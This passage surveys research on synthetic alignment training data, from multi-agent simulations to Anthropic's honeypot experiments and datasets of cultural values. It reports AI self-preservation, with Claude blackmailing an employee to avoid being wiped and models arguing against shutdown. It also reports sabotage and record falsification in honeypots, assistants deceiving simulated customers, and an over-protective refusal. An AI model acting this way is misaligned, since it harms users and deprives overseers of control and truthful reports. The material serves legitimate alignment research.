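GPT-4 judged the trained 30-billion-parameter model against alternatives on 100 questions from each of four datasets. The table lists wins and losses; the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Compared with | HH | Safe-RLHF | AdvBench | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision by fixed principles | 89–5 | 81–11 | 76–6 | 90–6 |
| Stable Alignment (simplified) | 80–4 | 80–7 | 78–13 | 73–13 |
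| RLCD | 66–21 | 62–18 | 44–41 | 50–33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65–26 | 64–30 | 74–21 | 58–33 |

The strongest competing method was RLCD, which creates preference pairs by prompting a model to be harmless in one answer and harmful in the other. On AdvBench the two methods were practically tied, since the difference was three wins, with a standard error of about nine.

The result for Stable Alignment is weak evidence about the original system. The original training code was not available, so Pang and colleagues had the base model write the comments and trained only on the highest-rated answers. Their version left out the GPT-4 society and the second and third stages.

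GPT-4 was also instructed to consider helpfulness and level of detail. When it judged only harmlessness on the HH questions, MATRIX's wins over RLCD fell from 66 to 46 and ties rose from 13 to 38. Much of MATRIX's advantage on these questions seems to have come from fuller answers.

Human raters may have had the same preference. Thirty-five volunteers each judged 25 pairs of answers to harmful questions, for 875 ratings per model, and preferred the 13-billion-parameter MATRIX model to GPT-4. When asked how to burn a car to destroy evidence, GPT-4 declined in one sentence. The MATRIX model wrote four paragraphs about the law, air pollution and the risk that the fire would spread. It also offered advice to anyone "concerned about protecting evidence", though the user wanted to destroy it. The ratings are good evidence that people like a refusal with reasons, but they don't cover dilemmas in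 which both options have merit.

The researchers also tested which parts of the training data mattered. Win rates are against the original model and exclude ties, so 93.3% means 84 wins and 6 losses. In the last column, the trained model also ran a simulation before answering.

| Training data | General ability (MT-Bench) | Win rate | Win rate with a new simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.99 | – | 92.0% |
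| Harmless answers | 6.50 | 89.3% | 21.4% |
| Harmless and helpful answers | 6.94 | 85.2% | 63.3% |
| The same, plus simulation text | 6.99 | 93.3% | 95.6% |

Adding the simulation text raised the win rate from 85.2% to 93.3%. With about 90 decided comparisons for each model, the standard error of this difference is between four and five points, so the gain is likely real but not certain. Pang and colleagues also did not test adding the same amount of other text.

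The effect is much larger in the last column. A model trained only on harmless answers lost most of its ability to benefit from a simulation, perhaps because it could no longer play a robber convincingly. Practice at playing all the parts preserved that ability.

### A theorem with strong assumptions

Pang and colleagues also set out to prove that MATRIX is better than revision by fixed principles, the method in *Constitutional AI*. They count a revision as successful if the new answer is harmless and helpful. Let ξ be the success rate of the fixed critique on the question where it works best. According to the theorem, MATRIX does at least as well on every question if

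√ξ < 1 − √(1 − e^(−λ))

This λ is unrelated to the one in Stable Alignment. It limits how much worse the simulation's critiques can be when the model uses them one at a time instead of all together, so a smaller λ means more reliable critiques.

For λ = 0.5, e^(−λ) is about 0.607. Subtracting it from 1 leaves 0.393, whose square root is 0.627, so the right-hand side is 1 − 0.627 = 0.373. Squaring that gives 0.139. The fixed critique must therefore succeed less than 14% of the time even on its best question.

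Pang and colleagues consider this condition easy to satisfy because general principles are too abstract for an untrained model to apply. However, they don't estimate ξ or λ, and the condition must hold for every possible question. If someone asks for a pancake recipe, a model with a fixed critique will usually give a harmless and helpful answer, and that one question is enough to break it.

The theorem also comes close to assuming its conclusion. In a long simulation, λ = 0.5 means that single critiques succeed at least 61% of the time on average (a geometric mean). The theorem further assumes that all the critiques together work at least as well as any one of them. These assumptions alone put MATRIX's success rate at about 61% or more, while the fixed critique never reaches 14%. The proof also lets the number of interactions grow without limit and treats them as independent, but the real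 simulations stop at 12 interactions and each action depends on earlier ones. The theorem therefore adds little to the experimental evidence for MATRIX.

### What later researchers kept

Much of the same group later used simulation to generate questions. In *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation*, Tang, Pang and colleagues (2024) created 1,000 agents from anonymised profiles and posts on the social network X. A model gave each agent a life goal and a plan, and the software grouped similar agents so that they had something to talk about. One question, about tuning a statistical model that predicts cars' fuel economy, came from the simulation of an IT manager taking a data science course.

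A Llama 3 8B base model trained on 20,000 of the resulting examples scored higher than Meta's instruction-tuned version on two tests of general helpfulness. Safety was only one of several subjects the examples covered. Meta's instruction-tuned model wrote the answers, so the values in them came mostly from Meta.

Other researchers assign roles without simulating an encounter. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) do not train the model. They tell it that it is a mother and a school principal, with no further description, and have critics in the same roles send its answers back for revision. They chose these two roles by testing many candidates on a safety benchmark. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the method cut DeepSeek-V3's unsafe answers from 81.4% to 3.6%. Role assignment alone reduced them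 only to about 59%, so most of the improvement came from the critics.

As guardians, however, a mother and a principal may be too protective. One of the paper's successful examples is a refusal to explain how people discredit legitimate dissent, though a journalist or an activist might have good reason to ask.

Simulating the consequences of a conversation can also change what training rewards. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants with simulated customers who could not see all the product details. When customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training, but the value they got from their purchases fell below zero. The assistant had learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. When customers rated the assistant after finding out whether the product met their needs, both satisfaction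 and value rose.

The choice of reward can also make a simulation harmful. Simulating the people affected does not help if the model learns only to persuade them. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), training Qwen and Llama models to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media increased misaligned behaviour in nine out of ten cases.

### Can one model speak for everyone?

If the same model plays the robber, the employee and the police officer, none of them can raise a concern that the model could not have raised itself. A norm missing from the model's training data will be missing from the scene, and the model's prejudice about a group will shape the lines it writes for members of that group. Simulated encounters between cultures have the same limitation, since one model supplies the values of both sides.

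Pang and colleagues accept that the simulation creates no new knowledge. They say its purpose is "activating the knowledge about societal norms already inherent in LLMs", which they think is fragmented and underused. Their results support this. Before any training, the 30-billion-parameter model with a simulation beat the same model without one by 81 to 7 on HH questions, although it received no outside information. The simulator's knowledge still mattered. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the first answers and the larger one ran the simulations, the results beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 61% of the time. When the models swapped roles, the figure was 47%.

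Recent models also often fail to mention affected people whom they can identify when prompted. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) gave four models 100 everyday dilemmas. With the usual instruction to think step by step, 15% to 31% of the answers named at most one party with a stake in the outcome. A prompt to list the stakeholders, consequences and unknowns before deciding reduced this to about 1% or less, without any training. For the two Claude models, longer answers accounted for the increase in the number of parties named. Naming more parties also does not show that the decisions improved.

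Realistic disagreement is harder to simulate. Cooper and Velásquez also had three characters with conflicting interests debate a dilemma and vote on a moderator's compromise. On one set, 95% of the debates ended in full agreement, and on another set of 30 dilemmas, no character rejected the proposal. The researchers interpret this as the characters being willing to change their positions when others address their objections. But real shopkeepers, residents and delivery drivers would be unlikely to agree so easily on closing a street, and the characters may agree because the same model plays them all and they share its dispositions.

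Characters agree even more easily when one model can see all their thoughts. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared conversations in which one model wrote both sides with conversations in which each character had its own model and private goals. Characters reached their goals more often when one model wrote both sides. In those conversations, they always made a deal when haggling over a price, whereas separately played characters often walked away. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 1,252 of the conversations written by one model did little to improve its performance when it played only one side. MATRIX's moderator reduces this problem by controlling what information each character receives, but the same model still writes every character's response.

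Recalling familiar norms is enough for a case like bank robbery, but simulating a contested question requires information from outside the model. The simulated shoppers had a fixed list of product features that could prove the assistant wrong, and the agents based on X profiles had real people's posts. The scene about the nurse who suspects a friend of stealing morphine has neither. The model can recall that patients suffer without pain relief and use that to improve a careless answer, but nothing in the scene can correct its guess about how far the other nurses would forgive their colleague.

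## Should the dilemma in a training example face the model or the user?

In the example of the missing morphine, the nurse has to decide what to do and the model only gives advice. The model could also face the dilemma itself. Suppose a hospital uses a model to manage its drug records and tells it to keep the ward's error count low. The day before an inspection, the model detects that doses are missing, and it can alter the entries. A training example could show it leaving the records alone and telling the pharmacist.

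Kutasov and colleagues made training examples in which the model faces the dilemma and others in which a user faces it and asks the model for advice. The first kind looks much more like the tests they wanted the model to pass. The second kind worked equally well with a small fraction as much text, although the two datasets also differed in other ways.

### What the training had to correct

The experiments used the three honeypot scenarios on blackmail, research sabotage and framing. In the blackmail scenario, the model handles a company's email and finds out that an employee called Kyle is about to have the model wiped. It also finds evidence that Kyle is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical action in 22% of runs, averaged over the three scenarios. Its pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail research, so its pretraining data could not have included descriptions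 of the test.

Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in fiction often do. In one variant of the sabotage test, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

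The table gives the results of further training by SFT.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Model faces the dilemma, good acts only, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Model faces the dilemma, best value instruction, 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| User faces the dilemma, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| User faces the dilemma, prompts not rewritten | 2% |
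| User faces the dilemma, answers not rewritten | 19% |

### Ten thousand good acts

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, which was to train on scenarios built like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. An LLM judge discarded the transcripts in which the assistant chose the unethical option. After training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting much the same temptation as in the tests, the student model still gave in 15% of the time. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training worked even worse, probably because that model was also poor at recognizing good conduct in these settings.

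A short calculation suggests why the filter taught so little. Kutasov and colleagues describe the answers as on-policy, which means that they came from the model in training. Without a filter, such answers have nothing to teach on average, because they already follow the student's own probabilities. If a filter keeps a share g of them, the difference between the kept answers and the student's usual ones is

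D_KL( kept ‖ usual ) = log(1/g)

With g = 0.78, which is only a guess from the test results, this is about 0.25 for a whole transcript, and the transcripts averaged 3,000 tokens. A student that matched the kept answers perfectly would always resist in those scenarios, but the signal is weak compared with the rest of the text.

### Instructions that disappear before training

The next version changed how the assistant explained itself. The researchers used context distillation again, but with a temporary instruction about values instead of a whole character.

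They tried six short instructions, on deference to human judgement, transparency, social norms, honesty, uncertainty and unjust rules. A combination of all six worked best. It described an assistant that admits its uncertainty, opposes deception and argues loudly against rules it finds unjust, but leaves the final decision to people. Training on data generated with this combined instruction, after the same kind of filtering for good acts, reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%. Cutting some of the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each gave similar results, so differences in dataset size did not cause the improvement.

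Two published excerpts show what the instruction changed. In the excerpt written without it, an AI that assesses damaged ships is competing with a faster but less careful system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging that system. The AI analyses its goals at length, then rules out sabotage in one sentence because sabotage would compromise the AI's integrity and create unpredictable risks. In the excerpt written with the instruction, an AI responsible for donor materials could alter performance data that will be used to judge it unfairly. It also declines, but first it lists its obligations, calls the alteration falsification, and plans to object to the criteria through proper channels.

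The second AI also describes itself as "explicitly opposed to deception", a phrase taken almost directly from the instruction. Once the researchers delete the instruction, the student's training data shows an assistant describing itself this way with no instruction to do so.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in an answer matter more than the act. The reasons are the explanation a user can read, since all these datasets had the model's separate thinking mode turned off. This is plausible because a single act fits many rules. An assistant that leaves a rival's software alone may be following a rule about sabotage, ships or getting caught. An explanation that mentions falsified records and proper channels rules out most of these and also applies to blackmail.

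### A bad instruction before a good answer

The appendix to *Teaching Claude Why* describes a further experiment with an instruction that begins "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals", which makes Claude misbehave more when used in a prompt. The researchers placed this instruction before very well-behaved answers in the training data. Training with the instruction reduced the misalignment rate more than training without it, but the researchers don't say by how much.

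One possible explanation is that the student learns more from an answer to which it assigned a low probability. If the student can only resist or take the bait, and resists with probability p, SFT pushes it towards resisting in proportion to 1 − p. In an invented example, p is 0.8 under an ordinary prompt and 0.3 under the ruthless instruction, so the push from the same answer rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The push grows whenever the instruction makes good behaviour less likely.

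The student also practises ignoring its system prompt. That is desirable when the prompt calls for ruthlessness, but a business that deploys the model would want it to follow legitimate instructions, such as to be brief. Developers who use this technique would therefore need to check that the model still follows ordinary instructions.

### How much do the reasons explain?

Outside researchers de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the idea on simpler behaviour in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on mathematics answers with the final result in a box. The model then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. When each training answer began with a sentence stating that the writer always boxes the final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%.

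A control weakens this apparently strong support, because it suggests that some of the benefit of adding a reason may come from adding any sentence at all. A neutral sentence, which mentioned only that the question came from a larger set, produced 62.5%. Other filler sentences produced between 21.5% and 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this.

They also trained a model to care about animals, using everyday questions about food, pets and pests. The model showed more concern for animals in new situations when the training answers based their advice on the animals' suffering than when they gave much the same advice for practical reasons. The same method made a model argue more strongly against its own shutdown, so training on reasons can reinforce a bad trait as well as a good one.

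A different experiment also suggests that filtering is weak. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of an AI using tools. In the harmful version, the AI sometimes shut down another agent's process or used resources without permission. The records contained no reasoning. The table shows how often each trained model leaked confidential information in a honeypot scenario.

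| Training records | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| With harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same, harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start | 15.5% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit suggests that the harmful intent had affected the whole record, perhaps through the choice and order of the tools. The experiment used only one prompt for each scenario, so the exact rates may not hold for other prompts. It also edited the transcripts, whereas Anthropic's experiment discarded whole ones. Even so, it shows that a filter that checks only actions can miss other things the writer put into the text.

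Khursheed and colleagues found less benefit from giving reasons. They compared three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from American interests. The three resulting versions of gpt-oss-20b differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty. This doesn't directly contradict Kutasov and colleagues, because all three versions learned from answers written by a model that had the constitution in its prompt and had to consider it while reasoning. The experiment varied the justification for the rules, and American interests are an unusual reason to be honest. But it does show that adding reasons to a constitution doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

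### Moving the dilemma to the user

Even when training on imitations of a test lowers a model's misalignment rate, the low rate may mean only that the model recognises that kind of scenario. The test would then no longer give much warning of other failures. Kutasov and colleagues saw signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model that had been trained on the synthetic honeypots. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

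In each example in the "difficult advice" dataset, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight, and asks the model what to do. The model has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Training on three million tokens of this data matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of honeypots.

The model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. It did better than the models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of honeypots. This is better evidence of a general improvement than the honeypot scores, since neither dataset imitated the assessment.

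By default, models that choose blackmail in the blackmail test often call it an ethical grey area and proceed because the stakes are high. In one excerpt, the model trained on advice examined its own position much as an adviser would examine a client's. It listed five options, including blackmail, telling the management about the affair and accepting the shutdown. It then considered whether the company had followed a proper process, decided that it had, and accepted the shutdown.

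### From a constitution to a piece of advice

Claude wrote the advice data in several steps. The researchers used Sonnet 4 for most of them because the larger Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. One published example from the data is about a power grid.

1. **Principles.** Claude receives the constitution and a short description of the problem, a model that is willing to take extreme action to advance its interests. It lists principles in the constitution that bear on this. The power-grid example would fit a principle about keeping people in control of important automated decisions.
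2. **Scenarios.** For each principle, Claude proposes several types of prompt and then a scenario for each type.
3. **Prompts.** Claude turns the scenario into a system prompt and a user's message. Here the system prompt sets up an adviser on cybersecurity who should bear human oversight in mind. The user designs the defences of a power grid in the Pacific Northwest. Staff must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network, a rule that dates from an automated response that cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the delay, and the user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%.
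4. **Better prompts.** Claude reads the prompt together with a trial answer and rewrites the prompt, partly to make the user sound more like a real person.
5. **First answer.** Claude answers the new prompt with a relevant part of the constitution in a temporary system prompt.
6. **Rewritten answer.** A new copy of Claude, which also sees the relevant section of the constitution, revises the answer to fit it more closely.

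In the finished example, Claude declines to recommend a number and leaves that decision to the grid's operations staff and executives, and possibly its regulators, because it lacks detailed knowledge of the network and the choice affects many people. It suggests finding out why the earlier automated response failed. It also offers, as options, letting software take small, reversible measures immediately while people approve larger ones, or approving responses to known attacks in advance. Claude warns against changing the rule mainly because the board is alarmed by an attack on another company.

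This advice is useful, although it doesn't give a figure to an engineer who wants one. It also reflects a particular view of how much an AI should decide. Its subject, how far an automated system may act without human approval, is close to the model's own situation in the honeypots, so the advice data is closer to the tests than its chat format suggests. The pipeline began with a description of the failing that the tests measure, and the principles followed from that description.

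### Was it the user or the rewriting?

Kutasov and colleagues repeated the process, leaving out one step at a time. Without the improved prompts, the misalignment rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full version's rate. Without the rewritten answers, it was 19%, almost as high as before any of this training.

Moving the dilemma to the user was not enough. The student learned very little from the unrevised answers, even though the model that wrote them had part of the constitution in its prompt. Revising them didn't require a stronger model, since Sonnet 4 could improve its own answers when given a draft and the relevant principles. Kutasov and colleagues expect newer models to need fewer steps.

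The figure of 28 also comes from an imperfect comparison of the two designs. Kutasov and colleagues rewrote the advice answers but describe no such step for the honeypot answers, which had a temporary instruction and a filter. Without rewriting, honeypots with the best instruction reached 3% and advice only 19%, although the honeypot dataset was about ten times larger. To isolate the effect of who faces the dilemma, an experiment would have to rewrite both sets of answers the same way and use equal amounts of each. The current evidence favours carefully revised advice over unrevised honeypots, but it doesn't show how well revised honeypots would do.

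The two kinds of data can also complement each other. In a separate experiment, the researchers took chat-based reinforcement learning tasks, most of them harmful requests, and added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts. Honeypot scores improved somewhat faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Part of the original problem was therefore the narrow format of the safety training, which a developer can vary without inventing new dilemmas.

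### Attempts to repeat the result

No outside group appears to have repeated the comparison between dilemmas for the model and dilemmas for the user. Lowet and Kurzeja, one of whom was a fellow in an Anthropic programme, came closest in *Constitutional adapters* (2026). They rebuilt the advice pipeline with Claude Opus 5 as the writer and a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, as the student. From 4,000 scenarios they kept 1,960 conversations, or 5 million tokens. They added 40 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, which Kutasov and colleagues had also found useful.

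Training left the student's original weights fixed and changed only a small add-on called a LoRA. For comparison, Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second LoRA on text made in nearly the same way, but based on a handbook of careful work and with users asking about topics such as gardening. They then gave the model access to a company's email and an opportunity to leak embarrassing information. The original model leaked it in 39% of runs. The rate was between 0.4% and 3.5% across three training runs of the constitution-based LoRA, and between 39% and 44% with the handbook LoRA.

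These results are good evidence that the content of the data mattered, because the two sets of text were so alike in form. A second type of add-on, which adjusts the model's internal activity, gave a less clear result. When trained on the handbook, it also reduced leaking, to between 12% and 20%. But it lowered the model's score on a standard test of tool use by 33 percentage points, which may explain the drop, since a model that can't use its email properly will leak less. This explanation fits the LoRAs less well. In one pair of runs, the constitution and handbook versions lost similar amounts of tool-using ability, 12 and 13 points, but only the constitution version stopped leaking.

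Advice made up only about a ninth of the text, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the stories. In a broader audit, the constitution-based LoRA reduced several other kinds of misbehaviour, but self-preservation rose from 2.0 to just over 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. The increase is only about as large as its margin of error, but it is still an awkward result for data that began from a description of an AI acting in its own interests.

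A different student model trained with this recipe will probably also lose some ability. At Anthropic, Claude learned from answers that Claude wrote. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained a Qwen model on rewrites by GPT-4.1, it picked up the intended trait more strongly than from its own rewrites, but it lost more accuracy on difficult science questions. In a larger Qwen model, they recovered most of a similar loss by mixing in the student's own answers to unrelated questions from the start of training. Adding those answers only afterwards also recovered the science score, but the good behaviour faded.

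### Limits of the tests and the explanation

Kutasov and colleagues worked with one company's training system and models, mostly in the Sonnet and Haiku classes. They applied the methods to every commercial Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but they have no systematic evidence on how the effect changes with model size. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

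The honeypots cover only a few situations, and the published ones may be too easy for newer models. Cooper and Velásquez tested four models on a blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario, and no model carried out the harmful action in any of the 48 runs. They concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. Anthropic has since explored a wider range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. The invented model with access to the hospital's drug records would face a temptation closer to these actions than to blackmail. Real incidents also differ from the tests. Khursheed and colleagues cite a Claude model that kept attacking real targets in 2026, arguing that they were simulated.

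No one has fully explained why training on advice to users changes what a model does with tools. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model learns ethical reasoning from the data instead of correct answers. The effect of rewriting the answers is consistent with this, but they did not separate the effect of the reasoning from that of other qualities of the revised answers.

Work on single values suggests that such effects are hard to foresee. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained separate models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how each changed the model's adherence to 66 values. If adherence to some other value goes from a to a′, the score is

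G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if it rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 scores 0.5, because training has closed half of the remaining gap to 1. The researchers then tried to predict these scores before training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted them (correlation 0.05). Comparing the model's internal activity when it applied each value worked much better (0.45), but left most of the variation unexplained. A developer who adds advice about human control of power grids therefore can't tell from the principle's wording which other values will shift, and has to train the model and test it.

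## Can invented people stand in for the values of real populations?

When "human values" means the values that surveyed people hold, every persona amounts to a factual claim about a group, such as what Brazilians think about strikes, and the claim can be wrong. By contrast, a developer can decide that its model should never falsify records, and training data that follows this decision is correct by definition.

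The easiest way to create such personas is to rely on what a model has already learned about a group, but this knowledge is skewed. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models with nationally representative surveys. The models' values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever culture the prompt named. A prompt that gives only a nationality may therefore produce a Zimbabwean character whose opinions are more typical of Canada.

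Some researchers have trained models on this knowledge anyway. *CAReDiO* (2025) describes one such method, CultureSPA, in which a model writes survey-style questions and answers them with and without a culture named in the prompt. The questions whose answers change become the training data. This data reflects what the model associates with a culture, whether or not people there would agree.

### Lily and Abdul

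In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) tried to draw out more of a model's cultural knowledge through conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo played both Lily, an American, and a partner from one of eight cultures, such as Abdul for Arabic culture or Javier for Spanish. Each conversation began with a question from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, or from the Pew Research Center's global polls. In one, the pair discuss whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life. Abdul strongly agrees, calling it a duty and an honour. Lily puts personal fulfilment first, but later seeks to balance it with family expectations.

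The researchers hoped that disagreement would produce reasons as well as opinions. GPT-4 extracted the statements about the partner's culture, discarded irrelevant ones and rewrote those that contradicted the survey. Software then grouped similar statements and kept one from each group. This process turned 4,100 survey items into 41,000 training examples, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo for each culture.

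Agarwal and colleagues describe CulturePark as using only the surveys' questions, but its prompts also contained answers. The prompt for a character named Abdul included the Arabic respondents' answer and an instruction to keep to it. Without this instruction, he contradicted those respondents on whether children suffer when their mother works for pay. The model was therefore inventing reasons for positions already fixed by the survey. Each culture had only one position per question, and "Arabic" covered the whole Middle East, so any disagreement among real respondents was lost before the conversation started.

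The fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 in five of the eight cultures at recognising hate speech, spam and similar content, and came close in the other three. These tests are weak evidence about values, and one of the five Korean datasets consists of English posts from Reddit. The fine-tuned models also came closer than GPT-4 to the published national profiles on a more relevant test, a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. However, the researchers chose constants in the scoring formulas to anchor the answers to Hofstede's data, which makes the distances from those profiles hard to interpret.

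In a final experiment, 24 people learned about a culture by chatting with either a fine-tuned model or GPT-4, then answered Hofstede's questions as they thought people from that culture would. Those who used the fine-tuned models gave answers closer to the published profiles (an average distance of 176, against 216) and were more satisfied (4.33 out of 5, against 3). Many found GPT-4 vague. But only two people studied each culture with each model, and all the models are now long out of date.

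### From a survey answer to a triplet

Agarwal and colleagues' PLURAL dataset starts from individual respondents to the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. In the 2017–2022 round they used, interviewers questioned 156,658 people, with a nationally representative sample in each country.

The survey's questions form 59 groups, and many of them have nothing to do with what a model should advise. The researchers sorted the groups using psychologist Milton Rokeach's classification of beliefs. Prescriptive beliefs concern how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient. Descriptive beliefs concern how things are, such as whether elections are fair. Primitive beliefs are foundational convictions, such as belief in God. Two of the researchers independently labelled every group and agreed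 on 79.7% of them. They kept the 35 groups that at least one of them had labelled prescriptive, and added six more on review. The 41 groups leave out faith and religious attendance, although for many respondents these would be the reasons for their prescriptive answers.

The released version covers 100 people from each of 20 countries, chosen to match the country's mix of sex, age and education. For each person and each group of questions, a model writes five preference triplets, each a prompt with a preference pair. Agarwal and colleagues report a total of roughly 500,000 triplets, though five for each of 2,000 people on each of 41 question groups comes to 410,000.

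One published triplet comes from a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. The survey asks people whether they have joined an unofficial strike, might join one or never would. The paper doesn't print her answer, but the triplet implies she said she never would.

In the first stage, the model receives her demographic details, the questions and her answers. It must turn them into a specific situation in which a user asks for advice, then take sides by writing a short answer that fits her values and another that opposes them. Here the user works in a factory that has had two accidents in a month, and coworkers plan an unofficial strike over safety. The preferred answer is to stay out of the strike, and the other is to join.

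In the second stage, a model expands each position into a full reply. The preferred reply warns that the user could lose the job and the family's income, and recommends reporting the hazards to the authorities. The rejected reply argues that management can't dismiss everyone and that waiting for the next accident is also risky. Three models share the writing so that no single one sets the style, and all of the text is in English.

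The survey determined which reply counts as better, but it contains nothing about losing a job or going to the authorities. The model made up these reasons, and the woman might have had others, such as a dislike of confrontation or a bad experience with a union. The preferred reply also refers to "the position you've shared", but the user hadn't shared one. The position came from the model's instructions in the second stage.

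The researchers checked 50 triplets by hand and found that 98% matched the direction of the respondent's answers. Many contained convincing local detail, such as the Japanese idea of *meiwaku* (being a nuisance to others). A few were plainly wrong, including one that placed a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

### Does the survey make a difference?

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the models against GLOBE, the study of middle managers that supplies the nine cultural dimensions. GLOBE has its own respondents and concepts, so a model can't do well by memorising answers to the training survey. Error fell in all five countries, with reductions ranging from 15.7% in Japan to 27.7% in India. Telling the original model the user's country reduced error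 by at most 6.3%.

These figures don't show whether the real answers were necessary. To test this for India, the researchers generated a second dataset from the roughly 1,300 invented personas in PersonaHub that mention India, using the same two stages and the same models. They then trained on about 5,000 triplets from each dataset.

| Training data for India | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
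| PersonaHub, 5,000 triplets | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| PLURAL, 5,000 triplets | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| PLURAL, all Indian triplets | 0.943 | −27.7% |

With equal amounts of data, grounding in the survey reduced the error more than twice as much as using invented personas did. This is the most direct evidence that invented people are a poor substitute for real ones, but it comes from one country. The survey also supplied the questions, and a persona such as an Indian software engineer may have led to triplets that barely touched on values. A fairer comparison would have a model guess how Indians answered the same 41 groups of questions.

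In the test of which reply was more typical of a country, 104 evaluators compared the original model with the one trained for their country. They chose the trained model an estimated 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. A smaller group compared the model trained on PLURAL with one trained on choices that Zhang, Milli and colleagues had collected from real people. They chose the PLURAL model 62% of the time in India, but only 52% in Brazil. That is a respectable result for synthetic data, since the other model had two to three times as many training examples for India and almost twice as many for Brazil.

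The evaluators saw only the scenarios on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker in ordinary use. Most of the Indian and Brazilian evaluators were also men under 40, whose idea of what is typical may differ from that of older women.

### What the data keeps and training loses

A country's model can move closer to its target without becoming distinctive. To find out where differences between countries might disappear, Agarwal and colleagues first tested the data by training a simple classifier to guess which of the five countries a respondent came from. Given the original survey answers, it was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

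For the generated text, the researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the rejected reply from the preferred one, and averaged the differences for each person. The subtraction removes much of what both replies share, such as the name of a city, and leaves mainly the contrast in values. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 89% to 78.0%, which doubled its error rate, but most of the information survived. The spread of values among people within each country also stayed about the same.

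Training removed much more of the variation between countries. The researchers measured the distance between two cultural profiles in the same way as the error. The real profiles of the five countries are 0.494 apart on average, while the five models trained with DPO were 0.089 apart, so DPO kept about 18% of the variation. SFT on the preferred replies kept 23% after one pass and 30% after two. The DPO models had only one pass, so the fair comparison is 18% with 23%, and part of SFT's advantage after two passes may come from longer training.

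These distances put the 27.7% improvement for India in a different light. Training reduced the error from 1.304 to 0.943, a gain of 0.361. Suppose that another country's model is 0.089 away from the Indian one. Its error on India's profile can then be at most

0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032

which is still a gain of 0.272. A model trained on Brazilian or Japanese answers would thus have achieved at least three quarters of the improvement for India. The true share may differ, because 0.089 is an average over all pairs of models, but most of the gain seems to be a shift that all five models have in common. The comparison with PersonaHub measured only the distance to India, so it can't show how much of the survey's advantage was specific to India either. Even the best Indian model remained further from India's profile than two of these countries typically are from each other.

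Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a similar loss with a different design. They used SFT to train six open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. Each model then answered 31 questions as various respondents, from prompts that gave their country, age, sex, class and other details. For questions with a scale of k options, the similarity of two answers is

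s = 1 − |y₁ − y₂| / (k − 1)

and for other questions it is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer and the real person's. Diversity is the average of 1 − s between personas from different countries. Both are percentages.

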